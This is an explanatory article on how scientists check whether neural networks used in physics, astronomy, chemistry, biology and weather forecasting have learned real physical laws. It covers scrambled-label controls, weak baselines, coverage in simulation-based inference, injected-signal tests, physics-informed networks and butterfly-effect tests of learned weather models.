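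The force was harder to recover. The cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces measures how well their directions agree. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The best design used positions relative to the star and learned how its internal values should change as a planet moved. In a single training run, it raised the average cosine from 0.34 to 0.54, equivalent to a constant error of 57°. Better forecasts also did not always mean better physics. A design that calculated movements from the distances between bodies cut the position error by more than two-thirds, but the angular momentum in its predictions drifted more.

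Models with more built-in physics are better at recovering the underlying law. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, notes that the law becomes recoverable when a network represents the bodies and the forces between each pair. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) used a network that learns an energy-like function and derives the motion from it. After training on 20,000 simulated trajectories, the network had a force error of 2.1%. The researchers supplied part of the answer, as with the sine wave that Aguilar and colleagues studied. The astrophysics review warns that assumptions imposed too rigidly can suppress the effect that scientists hope to find.

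### Scrambled labels, random features and missing inputs

Scientists usually have no known law to check a model against, but they can test whether its accuracy depends on the information that is supposed to matter. One way is to train the model on scrambled labels, as Sepich-Poore and colleagues did with the cancer data. If it still scores better than chance, the evaluation is faulty.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examines networks that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum, by predicting what each action will do. The researchers used probes to try to read the machine's position and velocity from the network's internal values. They expressed each error as a percentage of the error after scrambling, so a result near 100% would mean that the probe had found nothing. Networks that received images often represented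 velocity poorly, yet some still controlled the machines well. The researchers removed the parts of one network that had learned directly from the task score, so that it planned with its predictions alone. Its performance fell sharply on two of the three machines.

Scrambling data to test whether a network has learned a particular link can also destroy other patterns in the data. Mignan and Broccardo's 2019 review *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* describes a network that used maps of recent earthquakes in Taiwan to predict whether a large one would follow within 30 days. Its score was the share of large earthquakes it predicted minus the share of quiet periods in which it raised a false alarm. It scored 0.303 on the real records and at most 0.065 on randomised ones. Real earthquakes cluster in time and space, and randomising the records removes the clusters,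 so a network that had learned only that earthquakes tend to follow other earthquakes could also pass this test.

The random-feature control replaces meaningful inputs with random numbers. In *Predicting Reaction Performance in C–N Cross-Coupling Using Machine Learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) predicted the yields of a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen. Their model, a random forest of decision trees, used calculated properties of each ingredient, such as molecular vibrations. In *Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning"*, Chuang and Keiser (2018) argued that the experiment could not distinguish this model from one trained only on random features.

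Random features can work because they identify each ingredient. Suppose an additive has the random value 0.37 and its reactions in the training data yield 80% on average. The model can learn to predict about 80% whenever it receives 0.37, without any chemistry. This fails for an additive that was not in the training data, because its random value carries no information. *Response to Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling"* (Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, 2018) reported that chemical features were significantly better than random ones in out-of-sample predictions. That comparison is the right test of whether a model has learned chemistry, because accuracy on familiar ingredients is little evidence either way.

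Input removal tests a supposed explanation by taking away the information it requires, as Mignan and Broccardo did when they forecast aftershocks without stress. A well-known case in drug research involves DUD-E, a collection of molecules that bind to particular proteins, mixed with decoys that presumably do not. Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset*, trained networks on the molecules alone, without the proteins. These networks were about as accurate as networks that received both. Binding depends on how a molecule fits a protein, so the networks trained on molecules alone must have been using other differences between the binders and the decoys. The control shows that a high score does not require the protein, although a network that receives both inputs may still use it to some extent.

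### Weak baselines

Comparing a network with a simpler method, called a baseline, can show that the network adds nothing, but only if researchers choose a good baseline. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 papers on earthquake prediction with neural networks, nearly all of which claimed positive results. Only 47% compared the network with any baseline, and most of those used other machine learning methods as the baseline, which the researchers may not have tuned as carefully as their own network. About eight of the 77 papers used a basic statistical baseline, such as a model that assumes earthquakes occur at random times.

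Speed comparisons can be just as misleading. In a typical two-dimensional fluid simulation, halving the grid spacing creates four times as many cells and requires twice as many time steps, so the work grows eightfold. If a network is only as accurate as the coarse simulation but its developers time it against the fine one, the reported speedup is eight times too large. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 papers that reported beating a standard numerical method and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

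Biologists can test causal knowledge directly by switching genes on or off and measuring how other genes respond. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared several large networks with very simple methods. One baseline predicts the effect of changing two genes at once by adding their separate effects. If altering gene A raises the activity of gene C by 2 units on a logarithmic scale and altering gene B raises it by 1, the baseline predicts a rise of 3. None of the networks predicted the effects of these double changes better than this baseline, even though it cannot predict any interaction between the two genes.

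In July 2026, Posner and colleagues still described such models as failing to outperform simpler baselines. They also cited an analysis of two of them, Geneformer and scGPT, whose internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. That would explain the failure, because if one gene controls two others, their activity will rise and fall together, but switching off one of the two need not affect the other.

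### When prediction is enough

Liu and colleagues found that the network given 100 past positions, which mainly encoded ellipses, made more accurate long-range predictions than the network that encoded the force. They attribute this to the ellipse's greater resistance to noise. For someone who only wants to know where a planet will be, the network with the less fundamental model is therefore the better choice.

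An accurate but opaque model can also point scientists towards a law, as it did for physicists who used a network to study the forces between particles in a dusty plasma. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated orbits without physical labels. The researchers compared frequencies in the network's internal values with the sizes of the orbits and found that frequency scaled as orbit size to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. The evidence is modest, because the researchers knew which two quantities to compare, and the same comparison on the original orbits would have revealed the law. But it shows that training for prediction can preserve a simple regularity in a form that people can extract.

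In *The seduction of correlation*, the materials physicist Colombo (2026) takes the stricter view that AI is a welcome tool but should remain subordinate to theory, because accurate prediction is not the same as physical understanding. Models that only fit data may not hold outside the conditions they learned from, and their results are hard to connect with the rest of physics. Colombo doubts that even built-in physical laws give a network any insight, since they may only steer it towards answers that fit.

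The argument about reliability is strong, and the failures with forces and altered genes support it. Colombo's concern that AI results may not be falsifiable is less convincing, because an opaque model can make a definite prediction that turns out to be wrong. Colombo also holds that AI cannot generate theoretical ideas on its own, partly because reasoning models failed on complex problems in a 2025 study. Much stronger models have since replaced those, and such failures would not establish a permanent limit in any case.

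*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two models of Mars's path across the sky. One fits a flexible curve to the observed angles. The other calculates the positions of Earth and Mars on their orbits and derives the angles from them. Both can predict where to point a telescope on Earth, but only the second can predict where Mars would appear from elsewhere in the solar system.

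## Networks trained on simulations

In many inverse problems, scientists can accurately simulate what an instrument would record but can't easily work backwards from a real recording. Simulation-based inference trains a neural network on the simulations, which supply as many examples with known answers as the computers can produce. But the network learns how the simulated system behaves, so if the simulator is wrong, the network can pass every test on simulated data and still give wrong answers about the real world.

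### From simulated data to probabilities

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers draw random values of the parameters that they want to measure, such as the masses of two merging black holes. The range and frequency of these values form the prior.
2. For each set of values, a simulator computes what the instrument would record, including random noise.
3. A network trains on thousands or millions of these pairs. For each simulated recording, it returns a probability distribution over the parameters.
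4. Researchers give the trained network a real recording.

A common training score is the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true value. Suppose a certain recording comes from a heavy black hole in 80% of simulations and from a light one in 20%. If the network gives "heavy" a probability of q, its average score is 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is highest when q = 0.8. With enough examples, training therefore pushes the network towards the correct probabilities for the simulated world.

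### Coverage

Coverage is how often a network's stated intervals contain the true value, which researchers measure on newly simulated recordings. If a network's 90% intervals contain the true value in only 700 of 1,000 tests, its coverage is 70% and it is overconfident. Chance can't explain the shortfall, because a well-calibrated network's intervals would contain the true value about 900 times, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.

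*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) argues that overconfidence does more harm than excessive caution. An interval that is too narrow can exclude the correct value and send research in the wrong direction, whereas one that is too wide fails to exclude some wrong values.

One study tested seven methods, including some older ones without neural networks, on seven problems that ranged from an invented exercise to estimating the masses of merging black holes. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but even 131,072 simulations, the most the study used, did not always prevent it. Averaging the distributions from five separately trained networks gave better coverage than a typical single network, although the average could still be overconfident.

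Some of the methods concentrate their simulations on one particular recording. This saves computing time, but researchers have to repeat the whole procedure for every test recording to measure coverage. Hermans and colleagues did so 300 times for each setting, which would be impractical for most users. They recommend networks that can analyse any recording after a single round of training. Researchers can also recalibrate such a network, for example by reporting its 98% intervals as 90% intervals if they contain the true value in 90% of tests.

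*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) revisits these experiments and still considers perfect distributions unattainable and less overconfidence the realistic goal. It notes that score-based methods, which are closely related to diffusion models, and other generative models entered the field later. The 2021 comparison therefore can't show whether the newer methods are better calibrated, and researchers need to measure coverage for each network they use.

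A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would have perfect coverage, so good coverage doesn't show that a network is informative. Coverage is also an average, so 90% coverage overall could combine 80% for heavy black holes with 100% for light ones.

### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose an instrument's reading equals the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the prior is broad, a well-trained network gives the reading ± 1.64 as its 90% interval. Now suppose the real instrument also reads 2 too high, and the simulator leaves out this offset. The interval then has only a 36% chance of containing the true value, because the noise must fall between −3.64 and −0.36.

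Tests on simulated data would still show 90% coverage, because those data also lack the offset. A larger network or more simulations would only make the network match the faulty simulator more closely. Hermans and colleagues assumed throughout that the simulator was correct and described the gap between simulation and reality as a separate problem.

Researchers can account for a suspected error by varying it in the simulations. If they draw the offset at random with a standard deviation of 2, the network's interval widens to about ± 3.7. When the actual offset is 2, this interval contains the true value about 95% of the time. When the actual offset is 6, which is very unlikely in the simulations, that falls to about 1%.

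Uncertain inputs can greatly change the results of even a simulator carefully built by experts. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a study of CovidSim, a simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic that influenced British policy in 2020. A team that included Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling ran it thousands of times with different plausible inputs. In one scenario, the average death toll across these runs was almost double that of a single run with fixed inputs. Three of the program's 940 inputs accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation. A network trained only on runs with fixed inputs would learn nothing about this variation, so its uncertainty intervals would be too narrow.

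### The spin of the Milky Way's black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a network of radio dishes around the world that observes black holes. Like an MRI scanner, it records spatial frequencies instead of a picture. *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope III* (Janssen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used the telescope's 2017 data to estimate how fast two black holes spin, Sagittarius A\* at the centre of the Milky Way and M87\* in the galaxy Messier 87.

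The researchers started from simulations of hot, magnetised gas falling towards a black hole. They computed the radio image each simulation would produce, and then the data the telescope would record, including noise and calibration errors. They trained the network on millions of these synthetic data sets, according to *Self-learning neural network cracks iconic black holes*, an announcement from the Max Planck Society's computing centre (MPCDF).

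The networks estimated the spin of Sagittarius A\* at about 0.8–0.9, where 1 is the maximum, with the gas orbiting in the same direction as the spin. The spin axis points roughly towards Earth, at 20–40° from the line of sight. For M87\*, they estimated a spin between 0.5 and 0.94, with the gas orbiting in the opposite direction to the spin.

Janssen and colleagues checked whether measurement errors could have affected these results. They made 1,000 versions of the real data with different noise and calibration errors, and ran each version through the networks 1,000 times. Calibrating the Sagittarius A\* data in another way did not visibly change the results. Material between the black hole and Earth rotates the polarisation of the radio waves, so the researchers also tried removing half or all of the constant rotation, and the results stayed the same. The results changed when they added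 a rotation that varied over time, so they concluded that the network uses changes in polarisation to estimate spin and viewing angle.

Another network, trained on simulations based on a different theory of gravity, gave a similar viewing angle and electron temperature for Sagittarius A\*. But the black holes in those simulations did not rotate, so the agreement does not support the estimate of spin.

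The results for Sagittarius A\* suggest that the stated intervals are too narrow. The researchers used two equally good networks that differed only in whether they had trained for 50 or 60 passes through the data. One estimated a viewing angle of 29°, with an uncertainty of about 7°, and the other estimated 162°, with an uncertainty of about 2°. Because of a symmetry in the simulations, 162° is equivalent to 18° with the gas circling the other way. The two estimates therefore roughly agree on the tilt but differ on the direction in which the gas appears to circle, and each interval excludes the other estimate. The researchers preferred 162° because other instruments had recorded polarisation patterns that turned clockwise.

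For M87\*, the probability was concentrated around spins of 0.5 and 0.94, which are neighbouring values in the training simulations. Earlier work had disfavoured 0.94, and the researchers think the true value is probably between them. The two peaks may therefore reflect the spacing of the simulated spins more than the black hole's actual spin.

The simulator is a larger source of doubt. It assumes that the gas is pure hydrogen, that it loses no heat through radiation, and that the disk is not tilted relative to the black hole's spin. The networks gave wider distributions for real data than for simulated data, which Janssen and colleagues attribute to missing physics or gaps in the range of simulated parameters. A wider distribution is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure the simulator's error. In the example of the instrument that reads 2 too high, the error doesn't widen the interval.

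Several other studies also found a high spin for Sagittarius A\*, but many of them depend on similar models. The best model in a 2024 EHT analysis had a spin of 0.94, but its electron temperature setting was 160, compared with about 14 in the new work. For M87\*, an earlier machine learning study agreed closely with the new results, but it used a similar simulation library and could have the same errors.

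The astrophysicist Reinhard Genzel, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics, was sympathetic to the work but warned in Live Science's *'Artificial intelligence is not a miracle cure'* that the relatively low quality of the data could have biased the model in unexpected ways. The networks trained on simulated observations, and they estimated parameters, although the article says that the model trained partly on noisy telescope data and describes the result as an image. The tests with altered data answer part of Genzel's concern by showing that the known kinds of measurement error have little effect, but they can't rule out a bias from physics that the simulations leave out.

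### Adding known signals to real data

An injected-signal test uses real noise instead of simulated noise. Researchers add a signal with known properties to real data, run the whole analysis and check whether it finds the signal and measures it correctly.

Physicists who search for gravitational waves routinely use this test. Their detectors compare the lengths of two perpendicular arms, which change very slightly as a wave passes. The recordings also contain glitches, brief disturbances that are hard to simulate and can resemble a signal. Researchers calculate the wave that two merging black holes would produce, add it to recorded data and repeat this for many masses and distances. If the analysis recovers 30% of the injected signals of one type and finds three real ones, the best estimate is that about ten occurred. Because the researchers know each injected signal's true parameters, they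 can also measure the network's coverage in real noise. Hermans and colleagues used only simulated data for their gravitational-wave problem.

The test can catch only errors that affect the injected signal. If an instrument's background is 2 units too high, signals added to its recordings will have the same offset, and poor coverage will reveal it. But if the instrument amplifies incoming waves 10% more than its operators think, the test will miss the error, because a signal added to the recording by software never passes through the instrument.

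Physicists can also test the instrument by moving the detector's mirrors to imitate a passing wave. In 2010, a small group did this secretly at the American LIGO detectors. Their colleagues found the signal and prepared a paper on it before learning in 2011 that it was artificial. The test depends on knowing accurately how far the mirrors moved and on a theory of what real waves look like, so an unexpected kind of wave could still escape detection. Injections measure how many signals an analysis misses, but measuring how many it reports falsely requires other tests, such as decoys.

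### How ATLAS checked its networks

*Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H∗→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024) used neural networks and data from ATLAS, a large detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, to study Higgs bosons produced with much more than their usual mass. It measured the signal strength μ, which is the production rate of these bosons divided by the rate that standard theory predicts.

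The number of collisions alone can't determine μ, the strength of the Higgs signal, because the Higgs process interferes with a background process that produces the same particles. The expected count is μS + √μ·I + B, where S is the signal, B is the background and I is the interference, which is negative. With S = 10, I = −20 and B = 100, the count is 100 for both μ = 0 and μ = 4. The researchers therefore used 14 quantities that describe each collision, such as the particles' total mass and their angles.

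Each network here learns to distinguish simulated collisions of one type from an equal weight of reference collisions, rather than returning a distribution directly. If its output for a collision is s, then s/(1 − s) estimates how many times as probable that collision is under the first type as under the reference. An output of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. The researchers combined the ratios for all the collisions to compare possible values of μ. They averaged 10 to 70 networks for each estimate.

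*An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) explains why the networks need unusually strict checks. In a traditional analysis, a network only sorts collisions into groups, and physicists use simulations to work out how many to expect in each. A poorly trained network makes that analysis less sensitive but does not bias it. In neural simulation-based inference, the network's output is the probability ratio, so an error in it can bias the result.

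The main check on the networks' estimates is reweighting. Suppose 10% of simulated collisions with μ = 1 fall in a certain mass range, and the networks estimate that these collisions are on average 1.5 times as probable when μ = 1.7. Multiplying each collision's weight by its estimated ratio raises the share to 15%, and a separate simulation with μ = 1.7 should give the same share if the estimates are accurate. The ATLAS researchers reweighted simulations with μ = 1 to imitate μ = 0.3 and μ = 1.7, and the results closely matched direct simulations.

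A reweighted sample could match on each quantity separately but have the wrong combinations of values. The researchers therefore trained another network to tell reweighted collisions from directly simulated ones, and it could not. They point out that this test covers only a limited part of the possible combinations.

All these checks compare the networks with the simulator, so they can't show whether the simulator is right. To test the simulator, the researchers used control data, which are real collisions of a kind that contains very little of the signal. The number of particle jets in these collisions matched the simulation well, but this agreement is partly built in, because the researchers adjusted the size of the main background separately for collisions with no jets, one jet, and two or more. Other quantities, such as the total mass of the four particles, also matched well. The researchers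 compared these quantities one at a time, while the networks use 14 together.

The researchers allowed for remaining simulator errors by varying assumptions in the simulation, such as the measured energy of jets, and training more networks to estimate how each change would affect the probability of each collision. The final fit can then adjust these assumptions within set limits. A full analysis can include more than 100 sources of uncertainty, but it covers only errors that someone has thought of.

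The measured signal strength was 0.87, with an uncertainty of +0.75 and −0.54. The evidence for the process had a significance of 2.5 standard deviations, but the researchers had expected 1.3, so chance may have raised the result. The expected significance is the fairer measure of the method, and it was 0.5 for an earlier analysis of the same collisions.

### Uncertainty in a network's weights

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives different results because the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, start at random values (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026). Many sets of weights may fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions for new data. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (October 2026), Edeling and Coveney proposed a way to estimate this uncertainty without retraining the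 network.

Their method measures how steeply the training error rises as the weights change in various directions. If it rises steeply, the data determine the weights well in that direction. The method keeps only the few steepest directions, makes random changes to the weights along them and records how much the predictions vary. In each direction, the variance of the changes is

1/(βλ + 1/σ₀²),

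where λ is the steepness, σ₀² is the variance assumed before considering the data, and β determines how much the data count. In standard Bayesian statistics, β grows with the number of training examples. If λ and σ₀² are both 1, then β = 1,000 gives a variance of about 0.001, so the weights hardly change. Edeling and Coveney leave out the number of examples, and β = 1 gives a variance of 0.5.

One test of the method used a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. With only three directions, the method's 90% intervals contained at least 90% of the measured strengths in a held-out set. With the standard formula, the intervals contained only about 60%, even with 50 directions.

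That comparison is not an independent test, because the researchers kept adding directions until the intervals reached 90% coverage on the same held-out set of about 100 samples. Conformal prediction also sets its margins from held-out examples, but it has a proven coverage guarantee for new examples from the same source. The researchers' intervals also appear to include only uncertainty in the weights, while the measured strengths include measurement noise, so an accurate estimate of weight uncertainty alone should cover fewer than 90% of the measurements.

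The method worked less well on a network that generates molecules. Changing the weights in three directions reduced the number of chemically valid molecules from 8,692 to 4,435 out of 10,000. Edeling and Coveney treat this as a test of how sensitive the generator is, not as an improvement in its reliability. Highfield notes that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

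The method also examines only weights close to one trained solution, so it could miss a different solution that fits the data equally well. It ignores directions in weight space that hardly change the training error, although moving along them might strongly affect predictions for out-of-distribution data. It does not cover errors in the training data, such as leakage, confounders or a faulty simulator. If a simulator leaves out an instrument's offset of 2, every set of weights that fits the simulations well will give answers about 2 too high.

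## Physical laws as constraints and as tests

A network trained on simulations learns physics only through examples, but scientists can also use a physical law directly. They can penalise the network during training when its output breaks the law, which makes violations smaller but does not rule them out. They can also build the network so that its output cannot break the law. Or they can check the finished output against the law, which reveals violations but does not prevent them. Juelsholt's objection that atoms in a crystal cannot be motionless was a check of this kind. Passing a check is strong evidence only if the training did not already push the network to pass it.

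### Penalties for breaking an equation

A physics-informed neural network receives a position x and a time t and returns a quantity u, such as temperature. Training reduces the sum

data error + w × equation error.

The data error is the average squared difference between the output and known values, which may be only the starting state. The equation error is the average squared amount by which the output fails to satisfy the governing equation at a set of sampled points. The weight on the equation error is w.

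Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested this method on problems with known solutions. One was the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, which describes a pattern that moves at speed β without changing shape. If the pattern starts as sin x, the solution is sin(x − βt). The network found this solution when β was small, but when β was above 10 its error was almost 100%, about as bad as predicting zero everywhere. On an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, the error reached 93%.

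A very wrong solution can have a small equation error because small errors build up over time. Suppose β is 30 and the network returns a wave that moves at speed 29. This wave matches the starting state exactly, and the two terms of the equation, which should cancel, leave a remainder only about 3% as large as either term. But by time π the wave is half a wavelength behind the correct one, so its peaks are where the troughs should be.

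The network's output can also break the equation between the sampled points. A function that is zero everywhere satisfies the convection equation but not the starting state. The output could therefore match sin x at the start, drop to zero within the first thousandth of the time period and stay there. If researchers sample 1,000 points at random, there is a 37% chance that none falls within the drop, in which case both parts of the training error are zero.

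*PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) attributes the failures to overfitting, which would include cases like this one. Krishnapriyan and colleagues had blamed the training process. They showed that the same network could represent the right solution, but that the equation penalty made it hard to find. Lowering w made training easier, but the results then did not satisfy the equation.

They proposed two remedies, which reduced the error by a factor of up to 10–100. One starts training with a small β and gradually raises it. The other has the network learn a short stretch of time before moving on to the next. Researchers later developed related methods, such as causal training, which gives later times little weight until the network fits the earlier ones. Another method keeps sampling the points where the equation error is large. *Reliable and efficient inverse analysis using physics-informed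 neural networks* (2025) combines automatic weight adjustment with distance functions, which can make known values hold exactly. For example, if the output is sin x + t × N(x, t), where N is the network, it equals sin x at t = 0 whatever the value of N.

### Laws that the network cannot break

Conservation of momentum is easy to build into a network that predicts how particles move. The network calculates one force for each pair of particles, and the program applies it to the two particles in opposite directions. The forces always add up to zero, so the total momentum cannot change, even before the network is trained.

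A physical law narrows the possible answers but does not determine which one is true. Suppose a ball moving at speed 2 heads straight for an identical ball at rest. Conservation of momentum requires the final velocities to add up to 2, which allows (0, 2), (1, 1), (−1, 3) and infinitely many other pairs. If the collision also conserves kinetic energy, the squares of the velocities must add up to 4. This leaves (0, 2), in which the first ball stops and the second moves off, and (2, 0), in which the first ball misses. If a network predicts a miss when the balls collide, its prediction still obeys both laws. Similarly, a data-consistent image can be wrong because many objects may fit the data.

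A constraint can also rule out the correct solution. If researchers give a physics-informed network a wave speed of 29 when the true speed is 30, better training only brings it closer to the wrong solution. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) is about errors of this type. Building in momentum conservation would be a similar mistake if the particles exchanged momentum with something the model left out.

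### The growth of small errors in weather forecasts

Neural weather models show how much physics a network can learn from data alone. Most train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Given the state of the atmosphere, the network predicts the state some hours later, then takes that prediction as input to forecast further ahead. These models rival or beat the best physics-based forecasts on many common scores, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

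One test of the physics in neural weather models is whether they reproduce the butterfly effect. In physics-based simulations, tiny errors in the starting state grow much faster than large ones, especially in storms, and then spread to larger scales. This limits how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather, even with nearly perfect measurements. If the energy of an error instead doubled every day, whatever its size, each hundredfold reduction in the initial error energy would extend useful forecasts by another 6.6 days, without limit.

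Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather, an early learned model, completely failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, with small errors growing very slowly. LMU Munich, where Craig works, concludes that the model would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig tested Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. They started each model from five versions of the same weather that differed by only 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. In their most detailed physics-based simulation, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. Selz and Craig also checked the size of the areas where differences first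 grew, the type of wind that spread them, and whether the model implied a limit to predictability.

No learned model passed all the tests. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth. The other four did, but the growth had no clear link to rain and came from numerical noise. These models normally run on graphics processors, whose reduced precision can produce rounding errors larger than the tiny differences under study. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. A researcher who measured only the growth rate on a graphics processor might have concluded that these models had learned the butterfly effect.

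NeuralGCM's failure is particularly informative because the model has physics built in. A standard solver calculates the large-scale flow of air, and a network supplies only the smaller processes, such as cloud formation. The solver constrains the flow, but the network still uses ERA5 to learn processes that affect how tiny errors grow.

The failure does not seem to harm everyday forecasts. Uncertainty about the current weather is far larger than the differences in these tests, and the learned models reproduce the growth of errors that large fairly well. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate only if the starting uncertainty fell to about a tenth of its present level. They tested a single starting date, and they compared the models with another simulation because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with a tiny change.

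### Why less physical models can forecast better

Making a network more physically realistic can even make it less accurate. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. This should be practically impossible over long periods, because friction and mixing erase differences, so many past states lead to almost the same present. A physics-based calculation run backwards also magnifies tiny errors very quickly. Yet their network made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

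They attribute this to missing detail in the training data. ERA5 leaves out small, fast processes, and long time steps remove more. These processes would make errors grow quickly, but a network can learn their average effect on large weather systems without representing them. The system it learns is smoother than the real atmosphere and easier to predict in both directions.

Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously, the hourly network came closest to reproducing the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the daily network. Part of this drop may occur because the hourly network needs 24 steps to cover a day and can introduce an error at each one. It also produced small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains, so some of its fast error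 growth may not be physical.

A much simpler artificial system, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, gives clearer evidence. The researchers trained 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. The network trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but it forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately than the network trained on the least detailed data. Small errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in the latter network, which supports the proposed explanation.

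As with the planetary orbits, the less physical network is better for forecasts, such as where a large storm system will be in five days. But it is misleading about how far ahead weather can be predicted at all. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are most concerned about long climate simulations, where the missing processes may matter more.

### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Accuracy and physical knowledge also diverge in extreme weather. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, studied "gray swans", events that are physically possible but absent from the training data. They trained FourCastNet after removing every weather map with a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this excluded roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. As a control, they trained other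 networks after removing the same number of maps at random while keeping the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights.

The networks were then tested on 20 Category 5 cyclones with pressures below 970 hPa. The control networks forecast these storms fairly well. The networks that had never received a strong cyclone barely predicted pressures below 980 hPa, and when a forecast began with a very strong storm, they predicted that it would weaken. They scored as well as the control networks on global weather, so the usual measures did not reveal the problem.

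When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, the networks kept some skill there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures can be equally low. They draw their energy from different processes and have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts against a physical law. Above the layer of air near the surface, the pressure force towards a cyclone's centre should balance the effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

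g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV.

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre and f depends on latitude. The pressure surface is the height at which the air has a given pressure. With a wind of 50 metres per second 100 kilometres from the centre and f = 0.00005 per second, the right side is 0.0275 metres per second squared, so the surface should rise by about 2.8 metres for each kilometre outward.

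The cyclones in ERA5 obeyed this law. The forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the networks with full training data did no better than those trained without strong cyclones. The check therefore found a physical error but could not distinguish good forecasts from bad. Sun and colleagues point out that forcing the network to obey the law might not improve its forecasts of unprecedented storms, because the main problem seems to be the lack of similar storms in training.

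Newer learned models are much better at predicting where cyclones will go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts. Each system produced about 50 forecasts per storm, and the spread among them shows how uncertain its predictions are. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, a learned model called FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based system did. But FGN and GenCast, another learned model, tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based system stayed closer to the reference data.

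The storms generated by FGN and GenCast still had a realistic link between wind and pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues found a rank correlation between the storms' strongest winds and lowest pressures of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. FGN's training scores each variable at each location separately, so it does not directly reward this link. This makes the check more informative than it would be for a network trained with a wind–pressure penalty. The check is also loose, because the correlation would be the same if every wind were 20% too weak.

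These results do not contradict the experiment with missing cyclones, since the models had trained on decades of strong storms. Chalumeau and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models were still better at forecasting record-breaking extremes.

### Learning unequal forces in a dusty plasma

Physicists at Emory University built some laws into a set of neural networks, left others open, and then gave the result a test it could have failed. They studied dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas that contains fine particles. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues described the work in *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023), and the journal PNAS published it in 2025 as *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*.

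The researchers floated 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in argon plasma above a metal electrode. They scanned the plasma with a sheet of laser light and recorded each particle's three-dimensional position 200 times a second. A magnet kept the particles circulating, so pairs passed each other at many different distances.

The model assumes Newton's second law for horizontal motion:

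acceleration = forces from the other particles/mass + force from the surroundings/mass − γ × velocity,

where γ is the strength of the drag from the gas. A separate network calculates each term on the right. The network for forces between particles receives the horizontal distance between two particles but not their horizontal positions, so moving both sideways together cannot change the result. It also receives their heights, because the plasma changes with height. The researchers did not know the particles' masses, so they identified each one by its average height, since heavier particles float lower.

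The network did not require the forces within a pair of particles to be equal and opposite. Positive ions stream downwards past each negatively charged particle and gather beneath it. The upper particle repels a lower particle nearby, but the ions beneath the upper particle attract the lower one, so the forces on the two particles may not be equal and opposite. Newton's third law still holds for the whole system, because the plasma takes up the missing momentum. A network built to conserve the momentum of the particles alone could not have represented these forces.

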